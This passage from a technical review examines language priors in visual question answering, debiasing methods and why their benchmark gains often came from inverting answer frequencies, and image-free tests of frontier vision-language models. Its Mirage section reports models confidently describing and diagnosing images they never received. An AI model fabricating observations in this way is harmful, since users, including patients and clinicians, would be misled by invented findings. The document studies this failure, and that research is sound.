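In an experiment with real data, Huang and colleagues trained networks to classify items from pictures, text or both. The text-only network outperformed the one that received both. They also froze the joint network's image encoder and tested it without the text. Its accuracy was zero for some categories, including "fabric", that an image-only network could partly recognize.

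Both studies help explain how a model can fail to learn from an informative input, but neither includes a VQA experiment, and VQA differs from their tasks in important ways. In the proof, the weaker input always has some chance of winning because the starting weights are random. That randomness can't explain why the question has a consistent advantage in VQA, which most likely exists because the question predicts the answer much better on its own than the image does. The proof also predicts that joint training will do no better than the best single input, but Terao and colleagues found that adding the image raised accuracy by almost 23 points.

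Another difference is that VQA models usually start with a pretrained image network. Huang and colleagues exclude pretrained encoders from their analysis and suggest that pretraining may reduce the problem, so their theory applies least directly to the VLMs in use today. The theories make it plausible that learning the prior early slows visual learning in VQA, but they can't be used to determine how much of a trained model's reliance on the prior comes from this slowdown.

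### Shared data, question encoders and image features

Similar behavior in different models could also come from shared components. Many early VQA models encoded the question with an LSTM, and many used image features from the same pretrained networks. If either component causes the behavior, the apparent agreement between architectures is less surprising.

Nearly all the designs, including the neural module network with its separate LSTM, let information from the question reach the answer without checking it against the image. This matters more than the question encoder, which is unlikely to be the main cause because the question-only tests showed that almost any encoder can pick up the patterns in the questions.

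The image features probably contribute. If they lack the necessary detail, every model that uses them has to guess, and the prior leads them all to the same guess. The worked example shows that a model's vision has to be better than the prior before it changes any answers. The GQA-OOD results with a correct list of objects suggest that poor recognition makes a model depend on the prior, although it doesn't create the skew in the answers.

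The most direct evidence that the data matter comes from experiments that change the data and keep the architecture fixed, such as training UpDn on two versions of GQA.

A similar failure occurs in models that don't process language at all. Guo and colleagues trained three networks to recognize colored digits, then changed which colors went with which digits. They also changed which objects went with which actions in the Kinetics-400 video dataset.

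| Task | Model | Same associations | Changed associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Multilayer perceptron | 99.18 | 55.55 |
| Digits | LeNet | 99.36 | 57.39 |
| Digits | ResNet18 | 99.02 | 40.19 |
| Actions | I3D with ResNet50 | 55.92 | 52.20 |
| Actions | I3D with ResNet101 | 57.70 | 53.64 |

All three digit networks lost more than 40 points, although they range from a plain multilayer network to a fairly deep convolutional one. Their order means little because the scores of LeNet and ResNet18 have reported variations of 11 to 13 points. Both action models lost only about four points. Guo and colleagues suggest that this drop was small because the most common object in the videos is a person, and people appear in many different actions. In these experiments, the size of the drop depended more on the task and its data than on the network.

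Architecture and pretraining still affect how much accuracy drops. On VQA-CP v1, it fell by 29 points for the Counter model, 23 for UpDn and 13 for LXMERT, so the drops are only roughly parallel. LXMERT's smaller drop can't be attributed to better vision alone, because its pretraining data may have included some of the test questions.

The best-supported explanation is that models learn the prior from the data and depend on it because their vision is weak. Separating these two effects more precisely would require training the same architectures with several image networks and several levels of data skew.

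### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

The evidence that the VQA models discussed so far share a language prior is indirect. It consists of similar drops in accuracy and experiments that change the training data. Similar drops don't prove that models make the same mistakes, since two models could each lose 25 points on largely different questions. Few studies directly compare the models' wrong answers.

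Guo and colleagues compared models' output scores on wrongly answered questions with the distribution of training answers for the same question type. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions with no overlap. Most values were below 0.5, which they take to mean that the distributions were very similar.

That reading is generous, because the divergence between always answering "yes" and choosing "yes" or "no" by coin flip is only 0.31. They also expect an unbiased model's mistakes to be spread fairly evenly over all answers, but a model that confuses red with pink would make uneven mistakes even without a language prior. The result is compatible with a shared prior but doesn't show whether two models give the same wrong answer to the same question.

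*Inverse Visual Question Answering* (2018) starts with an image and an answer and finds questions to which a model would give that answer. Associations between the answer and objects mentioned in the question influenced the result in every VQA model compared. This suggests that the models share a shortcut, but the published comparison covers only three selected image-answer pairs.

Terao and colleagues measured agreement among nine models, including UpDn and versions of BAN and MCAN, on the VQA v2 validation set. For each question, they counted how many models gave the most popular answer. They also divided the questions into ten groups by how uncertain the image-only, question-only and combined models were.

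The nine models mostly agreed on the two easiest groups, which contain 44% of the questions and almost all the yes/no questions. In three groups of intermediate difficulty, all nine gave the same answer to almost half the questions, even when the human annotators had given five different answers. On the hardest questions, the models often disagreed with each other even when all the annotators agreed.

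These figures combine right and wrong answers. The models were right about 80% of the time on the easiest groups, so much of their agreement there must be on correct answers. On yes/no questions, two models that are both wrong will also usually agree, because there is only one other answer to choose. In the hardest group, where accuracy was about 10%, the question-only model was also very uncertain. The models' disagreement there doesn't count against a shared prior, because the questions didn't strongly favor any answer.

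Some of their examples show that models can share a mistake for reasons other than a language prior. Asked for the number of a bus, four models answered "24" when the correct answer was "15", but the question-only model answered "106". Several models called a book a "plane" or "airplane", probably because the open page showed pictures of vehicles, while the question-only model guessed "vase". For "How many couches?", the question-only model correctly answered "2", but at least three models that had the image answered "1". A useful test would therefore have to check both whether models share a wrong answer and whether a question-only model gives it too.

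*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested newer models on about 263,000 video questions with the video removed. GPT-5-mini failed on 69.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 75.5%. Both failed on 58.9%, compared with the roughly 52% expected if their failures were independent. The difference is clearer for the questions both models answered correctly, which make up about 14% of the total, nearly twice the 7.6% expected from independent models.

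These two models, from different developers, can answer many of the same questions from text alone. Gemini-3.1-Pro also failed on most of the questions that both missed, leaving 55.3% that none of the three could answer. The overlap could come from shared general knowledge or from clues in the answer options. The comparison doesn't show whether the models chose the same wrong answers.

VLMs don't inevitably fail on the same images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested 19 VLMs on 1,200 images of objects with the texture of something else, and found only 6 that every model got wrong. However, one correct model is enough to exclude an image from that count, and the test concerns conflicting visual cues rather than a language prior. A more direct test for language priors is to show several models an image that contradicts a common expectation, so that the likely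 wrong answer is known in advance.

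## Training methods meant to remove the prior, and why their scores rose

A debiasing method changes a model's architecture, loss or training data to stop it from relying on the language prior. Each method also tests an explanation for that reliance. Giving less weight to examples with the usual answers should help if models guess because those examples dominate the training loss, whereas if they guess because a path from the question to the answer bypasses the image, the fix should be to block that path. Researchers usually report scores on both VQA-CP v2, where the usual training answers are wrong in the test set, and VQA v2, where they remain good guesses.

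A higher score on VQA-CP doesn't necessarily mean that a model sees better. Take the earlier example in which "yes" is the right answer to 80% of the training questions and a visual cue is correct 70% of the time:

| Strategy | Accuracy with 80% "yes" | Accuracy with 20% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 80% | 20% |
| Follow the cue | 70% | 70% |
| Always "no" | 20% | 80% |

Ordinary training leads to the first strategy. A method that makes the model follow the cue raises its score by 50 points on the flipped test and lowers it by 10 on the ordinary one, without changing the model's vision. A method that makes the model always answer "no" raises the flipped-test score even more, although the model then ignores the image completely.

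### GVQA: separating concepts from answer types

Agrawal and colleagues built GVQA (short for "Grounded VQA") on top of stacked attention. It answers "What color is the dog?" in five steps:

1. A classifier decides whether this is a yes/no question.
2. The model removes the question type, "What color is the", and uses the remaining words to find the relevant part of the image.
3. About 2,000 small classifiers each judge whether that part shows a certain concept, such as "black", "dog" or "furry".
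4. A separate network reads the whole question and predicts which of 50 groups of answers is the right one, in this case colors.
5. A final network combines the recognized concepts with the predicted group and answers "black".

The model handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", a fixed rule extracts the word "shorts", and another network checks whether the classifiers have recognized shorts in the image.

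GVQA raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 24.96% to 31.30%. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. On "other" questions it rose only from 21.74% to 22.14%.

Agrawal and colleagues then replaced GVQA's parts one at a time and tested each version on VQA-CP v1, where stacked attention scores 26.88% and the original GVQA scores 39.23%. Replacing the rule that extracts "shorts" with a trained LSTM lowered accuracy to 27.28%, which removed almost all of the gain over stacked attention. Giving the concept classifiers the full question lowered accuracy to 33.55%. Replacing the network that predicts the answer group barely changed accuracy (39.40%).

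GVQA's handling of yes/no questions matters more than its main idea, the separation of concepts from answer types. In yes/no questions, opening words such as "is the" never reach the network that chooses between "yes" and "no". This is fairly direct evidence that letting the question's words directly influence the answer allows a model to learn the prior.

With this design, accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 52.02% to 48.24%. It rose three points on yes/no questions but fell nine on "other" questions. Errors in the design's separate parts are a likely reason, since the network that predicts the answer group was right only 54% of the time on VQA-CP v1.

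### An adversary that reads the question

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, left the architecture alone and changed the training. They attached a small question-only network to the part of the model that encodes the question. This network learns to predict the answer from the encoded question, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. If $L_{\text{VQA}}$ is the usual loss and $L_Q$ the loss of the question-only network, the training objective is

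$$\min_{\text{VQA model}}\;\max_{\text{question-only network}}\; L_{\text{VQA}}-\lambda L_Q$$

In practice, the gradient from the question-only network changes sign when it reaches the encoder.

The difficulty is that an encoding that reveals nothing about the answer can't even convey that the question is about a color. If $\lambda$ is too large, both networks fail. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards a large difference between the two networks' uncertainty:

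$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,I)$$

A model may still expect the sky to be blue, but it should become more certain after it has seen the image.

With stacked attention, the adversary alone raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 24.96% to 27.24%, and the two terms together raised it to 33.29%. As intended, they also made it harder to predict the answer from the question encoding alone. A question-only network answered 13.85% of the VQA-CP v2 training questions correctly with the new encodings, compared with 24.84% with the original ones.

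The result for UpDn is less encouraging. Accuracy rose by 23 points on yes/no questions but fell by almost 11 points on "other" questions, so overall accuracy rose only from 39.74% to 41.17%. The encoder had probably lost information the model needed to distinguish between kinds of "other" questions.

Grand and Belinkov (2019) examined the side effects of adversarial training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) reports that their model scored 42.33% on VQA-CP v2 but only 51.92% on VQA v2. Ordinary UpDn models score 60% to 64% on VQA v2. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) mentions noisy gradients and unstable training as further drawbacks.

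### RUBi: masking the scores

A question-only model can also be used alongside the main model during training. It accounts for the answers that are easy to guess, so the main model learns from the rest. Only the main model is used at test time.

In *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), the partner produces a mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. The mask multiplies the main model's scores before the calculation of the loss:

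$$\tilde f(Q,I)=f(Q,I)\odot\sigma\big(m(Q)\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the main model's scores, $m$ is the question-only network, $\sigma$ maps that network's output to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication.

Suppose the question is "What color is the banana?" and the mask favors "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.30, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The mask therefore increases the green banana's loss from about three times the yellow banana's to 20 times.

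RUBi raised the accuracy of a simple baseline on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%. It also raised the accuracy of stacked attention from 24.96% to 37.63% and of UpDn from 39.74% to 44.23%. The baseline's yes/no score rose by 26 points, but its score on "other" questions didn't change.

Two further results suggest that better vision wasn't the main reason scores rose. Resampling the training data to make all answers equally common within each question type, without a partner model, raised the baseline's score to 42.11%. RUBi also barely changed how well the models' attention matched the image regions that people used. The correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for the baseline and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn.

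### The learned-mixin method

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a partner that sees only the question type. In their simplest method, the "bias product", they multiplied its probabilities $b$ by the main model's probabilities $p$ and trained the main model on the result:

$$\hat p(a)\;\propto\;p(a)\,b(a)$$

Training pushes $\hat p$ toward the true distribution $P(A\mid Q,I)$. If $b$ already supplies the language prior, the main model only has to learn the other factor in Bayes' rule, $P(I\mid A,Q)$. In the visual cue example, when the cue points to "no", the probabilities are 63% for "yes" and 37% for "no". Dividing them by the prior (80% and 20%) gives 0.79 and 1.84, so the main model on its own has learned to follow the cue and answers "no".

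On VQA-CP v2, however, this method raised UpDn's accuracy only from 39.18% to 39.93%. An experiment with artificial data suggests a reason. When the main model could detect that the partner was unreliable, it learned to cancel the partner's contribution. It gave the partner's top answer a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

Clark and colleagues therefore let the model decide how much to trust the partner on each example $x$:

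$$\hat p=\text{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big)$$

The weight $g(x)$ in the "learned-mixin" method can't be negative. It was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer "no" was right, and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense. The method scored 48.69%.

A model can evade this method by building the prior into $p$ and setting $g$ to zero. To prevent that, the full version, LMH, adds a penalty proportional to the entropy of the partner's contribution:

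$$R=w\,H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big)$$

A larger $g$ usually makes this contribution more decisive and the penalty smaller. LMH reached 52.05% on VQA-CP v2.

The penalty may do more than remove the prior. If $\hat p$ matches the true distribution, then

$$p(a)\;\propto\;\frac{P(a\mid Q,I)}{b(a)^{g}}$$

When $g$ is above 1, the partner is biased too strongly toward the usual answer, so the main model has to be biased against it to compensate. With $g=2$ in the same example, the main model no longer follows the cue and always answers "no". It does so even when the cue points to "yes", because 90% divided by 0.64 is less than 10% divided by 0.04.

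This calculation is a simplification, but LMH used weights of almost 6 for some questions, and its scores fit the idea. Teney and colleagues report that the learned-mixin method scores 63.26% on VQA v2 without the penalty and 56.35% with it. Accuracy on yes/no questions falls from 81.16% to 65.06%.

### CSS: training on edited examples

Chen and colleagues' method, counterfactual samples synthesizing (CSS), creates extra training examples by hiding part of the image or question. To hide part of an image, it follows four steps:

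1. Find the objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each of these objects contributes to the probability of the correct answer, and select the most important ones.
3. Remove the selected objects from the image.
4. Show the model only the selected objects. If its top predictions include a correct answer, that answer no longer counts as correct for the image without those objects.

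If the question is "What color is the man's tie?" and the answer is "green", the edited example keeps the question, hides the tie and teaches the model not to answer "green". CSS similarly edits questions by masking important words but keeping the question type.

CSS raised an ordinary UpDn model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only slightly, from 39.68% to 41.16%. Combined with the bias product, it raised accuracy from 39.86% to 48.32%. With LMH, it reached 58.95%, then the highest published score.

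Hiding objects without editing questions raised the bias-product model's accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.96% to 74.98%, while accuracy on "other" questions fell slightly. A model that learns not to give the usual answer to a yes/no question in effect learns to give the opposite one, which is usually right on VQA-CP, so the gains don't all come from a better grasp of the missing object.

### HINT and SCR: teaching a model where to look

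Another approach is to train the model to use the parts of the image that people consider relevant. In *Taking a HINT* (2019), Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues used maps showing which regions of a blurred image people uncovered to answer a question. These maps cover about 6% of the VQA data.

HINT estimates a region's importance to the model from gradients. If $o$ is the score of the correct answer and $v_{r,i}$ are the features of region $r$, the importance of the region is

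$$\alpha_r=\sum_i\frac{\partial o}{\partial v_{r,i}}$$

The method compares regions in pairs. If people considered one region more important and the model ranks the other higher, the loss increases by the difference between the two $\alpha$ values. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried to correct the model's attention weights directly, but this didn't reduce its reliance on the prior. A model can attend to the right region without using its content in later layers.

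HINT scored 46.73% on VQA-CP v2, about seven points above UpDn. Self-critical reasoning (SCR), a related method by Wu and Mooney (2019), has a published score of 49.5%. SCR penalizes a model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, and when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

### The trade-off between the two tests

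The table shows each method's effect on the two datasets, with models trained separately on each. The two learned-mixin scores on VQA v2 come from Teney and colleagues. The baseline for those scores comes from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who used the same public version of UpDn as Clark and colleagues.

| Method | Base model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA | Stacked attention | 24.96 → 31.30 | 52.02 → 48.24 |
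| Adversary with entropy term | Stacked attention | 24.96 → 33.29 | 52.41 → 52.31 |
| Adversary with entropy term | UpDn | 39.74 → 41.17 | 63.48 → 62.75 |
| RUBi | Simple baseline | 38.46 → 47.11 | 63.10 → 61.16 |
| Learned-mixin | UpDn | 39.18 → 48.69 | 63.48 → 63.26 |
| LMH | UpDn | 39.18 → 52.05 | 63.48 → 56.35 |
| HINT (rerun) | UpDn | 40.1 → 48.2 | 64.4 → 61.3 |
| SCR (rerun) | UpDn | 40.1 → 49.1 | 64.4 → 61.3 |

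Every method raised scores on VQA-CP v2 and lowered them at least a little on VQA v2. Some loss is reasonable, because a model that stops using the prior also loses the points it got by using it. The scores alone can't show whether the model relies more on the image instead.

### Random regions work as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether HINT and SCR raise scores because models learn to use the right regions. They reran both methods with human guidance, with guidance favoring regions people considered irrelevant, and with random guidance. The table gives averages over five runs.

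| Regions in training | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 61.3 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 60.3 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 59.5 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1 | 59.4 | 49.2 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP v2, the choice of regions made almost no difference to the overall score. Even random regions that changed on every pass through the data gave the full gain of eight or nine points. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. The version of HINT with relevant regions agreed with each of the other three (both right or both wrong) on 90% to 92% of questions, and with plain UpDn on 84%.

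Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. UpDn scored 84.0% on the VQA-CP v2 training questions, compared with 73.9% after HINT and 75.9% after SCR.

To test this explanation, they replaced the guidance with a loss that tells the model to give every answer a score of zero, whether or not it is correct:

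$$L=\text{BCE}(p,\,a)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(p,\,0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. The second term of the loss contains no information about the image or the correct answer. It penalizes high-scoring answers most, and these are often the usual ones. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP v2, about the same as HINT or SCR.

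The results by answer type help explain this. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but on "other" questions only from 47.2% to 47.5%. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so anything that weakens the tendency to answer "no" will raise the score.

### A test that rewards inverted guesses

Teney and colleagues made a broader criticism based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They described three problems with how researchers had used VQA-CP.

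The answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set, and a method can exploit this without using the image.

Second, many researchers used the test questions to choose their settings and stopping points, as Kervadec and colleagues also noted. Clark and colleagues say they did this for LMH's entropy penalty. This practice can favor inversion even if nobody intends it.

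Third, researchers usually checked for side effects by retraining the model on VQA v2, which has more balanced answers. This produces a second model, so the check may miss side effects in the first.

To demonstrate these problems, Teney and colleagues tested three deliberately crude methods:

- The first guesses at random but favors answers that were rare in training for the same question type.
- The second runs an ordinary UpDn model, discards its top answer and gives the next one.
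- The third trains UpDn on additional examples that pair each question with a random image, and penalizes it for giving the original answer a high score.

The "held-out" column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions kept back from the VQA-CP training data, which have the same answer frequencies as the rest of that data.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out | VQA v2 after retraining |
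|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| Inverted random guesses | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 | 27.52 |
| Top answer discarded | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| Random images | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

Inverted guessing scores slightly higher overall than GVQA without processing the image. On yes/no and number questions, it beats every published method in Teney and colleagues' comparison. Training with random images has higher overall accuracy than every method in that comparison, but lower than CSS with LMH, which reaches 58.95%.

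Training with random images reduced accuracy on the held-out questions by 10.5 points, but the retrained model lost only 2.7 points on VQA v2, the usual check for side effects.

Most of each method's estimated gain came from yes/no questions. The published scores imply that about 29% of the VQA-CP v2 test questions are yes/no questions, 15% ask for a number and 56% are "other" questions. With these shares, yes/no questions account for an estimated 5.7 points of GVQA's 6.3-point gain, 7.5 of RUBi's 8.7 and 8.8 of LMH's 12.3.

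Teney and colleagues point out that a simple classifier can identify the type of answer a question needs more than 99% of the time. A system could therefore use inverted guesses for yes/no and number questions and a VQA model for the rest. If that model matched LMH's accuracy on "other" questions, the system would score about 58%, close to the record, while ignoring the image for 44% of the questions.

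These methods show that the prior is easy to disturb and that it determines many yes/no answers. They provide much less evidence that blocking the prior makes a model use the image better, because better use of the image should also improve accuracy on "other" questions.

### Defenses and better tests

Some of the evidence from Shrestha and colleagues favors human guidance. HINT with relevant regions raised the correlation between the model's sensitivity to each region and the human maps from 0.01 to 0.10, while random regions raised it to between 0.05 and 0.06. SCR had the same overall score with relevant and random regions, but it scored 48.0% on "other" questions with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. It did better on yes/no questions with random regions. The choice of regions matters somewhat, but not enough to explain the gain in the overall score. Even after HINT with relevant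 regions, the most influential region for 70% of the correct answers was not among the three most relevant ones.

Selvaraju and colleagues also maintain that HINT doesn't reduce accuracy on VQA v2. Shrestha and colleagues found small improvements when they trained on the full VQA v2 training set. But when they used only the questions with human maps, as in their VQA-CP experiments, accuracy fell steadily during training.

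A model with imperfect vision has to lose training accuracy when it gives up a useful prior, as the drop from 80% to 70% in the cue example shows. Shrestha and colleagues are therefore too strict when they expect a model that really uses the image to improve on both the training and test questions. A drop in training accuracy doesn't show that a method has failed. The results with random regions are much stronger evidence of failure.

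Clark and colleagues also tested LMH on tasks without images. In one, a misleading sentence added to a passage resembles the question but doesn't answer it. LMH raised the score on this test from 42.54 to 51.84, even though the test doesn't involve inverted answer frequencies. Training beside a biased partner can evidently do more than exploit VQA-CP. But the score on ordinary passages fell from 80.61 to 75.94, and Clark and colleagues again used the test data to choose the settings.

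Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful, provided that researchers use it differently. They recommend testing the same trained model on both the VQA-CP test and held-out training questions, concentrating on "other" questions, and averaging small differences over several runs. They also compared methods trained and tested only on "other" questions:

| Method | Held-out questions | VQA-CP v2 test |
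|---|---|---|
| Actively seeking | 45.46 → 46.79 | 31.09 → 34.25 |
| Gradient supervision | 54.74 → 56.10 | 43.33 → 44.70 |
| Unshuffling | 54.74 → 53.98 | 43.33 → 48.06 |
| Random images, mild version | 59.14 → 56.89 | 45.96 → 47.95 |

The first two methods improve on both sets of questions, which inverting the answer frequencies can't achieve. Both learn from extra information, the first from additional data and the second from counterfactual examples. Teney was an author of the first three methods, so an independent replication would make these results more convincing. The first two methods also gain between one and three points, far less than the overall gains that made earlier methods look successful.

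## Pretrained vision-language models with the image removed

During pretraining on web text, a VLM may have learned the general knowledge that answers a question, or even the benchmark's own questions and answers. VQA-CP works poorly for these models because experimenters can't remove what the model learned from that text. They can still withhold the image, and the model's score without it is called image-free accuracy.

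Image-free accuracy describes a particular model, with the same weights that people use in practice, whereas a question-only score describes a dataset. A visual question without its image is an unusual input, and the model may reply that no image is attached, guess, or describe a picture that doesn't exist. Refusals count as wrong, so a model that could have guessed well may still score below chance.

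### Early attempts to filter the questions

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested more than 20 text-only language models on six benchmarks for vision-language models. Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU correctly, compared with 22.1% for random choice. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, both science benchmarks, at least six of eight strong language models answered correctly. Some questions needed only general knowledge ("What is the capital of Nebraska?"), and others contained their own answer ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"). The paper also introduced MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions. People selected these questions after a filter had discarded any that more than two of the eight models could answer.

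The project also proposed testing for leaked benchmark questions by comparing a VLM's image-free accuracy with that of the language model it was built on. If the VLM does better, it may have seen the questions during its training on images and text. The evidence for leakage in two striking cases looks weaker once the language model gets two worked examples, which reduce refusals and answers in the wrong format.

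| VLM | Benchmark | Its language model, no examples | Its language model, two examples | VLM without images | VLM with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE | MMMU | 25.7 | 35.1 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| Yi-VL-34B | ScienceQA | 53.6 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 |

Yi-VL's advantage over its language model shrinks from 15 points to less than one, and Sphinx's shrinks from 17.9 to 8.5. Sphinx's remaining advantage could still come from leaked questions or from training on similar ones.

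Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, filtered MMMU in a similar way. They had four text-only models answer each question ten times and dropped the questions that at least three of the models got right more than five times. Experts then raised the number of options from four to ten and removed 70 more questions, which left 1,730. In another version, the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photograph. GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% when the question was in the image.

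This filter is lenient because a question stayed in the benchmark even if two of the four models could answer it every time. The filter also can't remove questions that only later, more knowledgeable models can answer from the text.

### Frontier models without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the image-free test on four frontier models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

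The evaluation used six benchmarks: MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME for general subjects, VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM for general medicine. The prompts were identical with and without the images and did not indicate that anything was missing. They included instructions to base the answer on the image and, for most of the benchmarks, to choose exactly one option.

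The main measure, the "mirage score", divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks toward the top of that range.

A "mirage" is a related behavior in which a model describes, without expressing doubt, an image it never received. Asadi and colleagues measured this separately, using 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories and no images. GPT-5 judged whether each response acknowledged that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of the frontier models' responses did neither. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

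Some of the invented details are very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd it was never shown. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. These two answers can't both come from a clue in the question, so a mirage doesn't always mean that the question reveals the answer. A model can have a high mirage rate and still answer no better than chance.

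When asked to diagnose medical images it had not received, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it answered "normal". The experiment used 200 runs for each of five kinds of image, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment measures how the model responds to a false claim as well as to a missing image. A failed upload could produce the same situation in a real system.

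### Correcting for chance

A ratio of 70% to 80% sounds as if the models hardly need the images, but part of it is luck. Someone who knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If $A_0$ is accuracy without images, $A_1$ accuracy with them and $c$ the accuracy of random guessing, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

$$\frac{A_0-c}{A_1-c}$$

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The table uses those counts. Chance is 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two benchmarks, whose questions have options A to E.

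| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
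| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The average ratio falls from 0.63 to 0.47. That is still high for a model given no image, and every image-free score in the table is well above chance.

Asadi and colleagues also say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. This would mean that the ratio of image-free accuracy to accuracy with images is always above 0.5, but their counts contain two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. The counts may come from a separate run. The claim means little on VQA-RAD because all 430 questions are yes/no, so random guessing scores 50% on average and images can add at most another 50 points.

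Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. It may depend less on the text, or it may be more likely to decline or hedge when the image is missing. If it sometimes gave no answer, subtracting the full chance rate overcorrects for guessing.

There is also some doubt about which version of MMMU-Pro the figures refer to. Asadi and colleagues describe it as having four options. A four-option version exists, and Vals AI has used it for its evaluations, but Yue and colleagues include it only for comparison. Their official score averages the ten-option and screenshot versions. The scores with images in *Mirage* match published ones. Vellum's *Google Gemini 3 Benchmarks*, a secondary source, gives 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 76.0% for GPT-5.1, and the MMMU-Pro row of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* also lists 81.0%.

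If the published scores come from the official version and the image-free scores from the four-option one, the ratios compare two different tests. Models usually score higher with four options, so the true ratios would be lower. If the image-free run used ten options, chance is about 13%, and GPT-5.1's corrected ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.56. In either case, GPT-5.1 keeps roughly half of its above-chance accuracy or less without the image.

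### Telling the model to guess

GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues tested a "guess mode", in which they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy dropped on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two. If the added text made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

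One proposed explanation is that the model works in two regimes. When it responds as if there were an image, it draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it has been told it is guessing. That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The note may make the model more cautious or shorten its reasoning. It also asks for a written justification, so the two conditions differ in more than one way.

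Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. Whatever the explanation for this result, it means they will miss some of these questions.

### A text-only model on a radiology test

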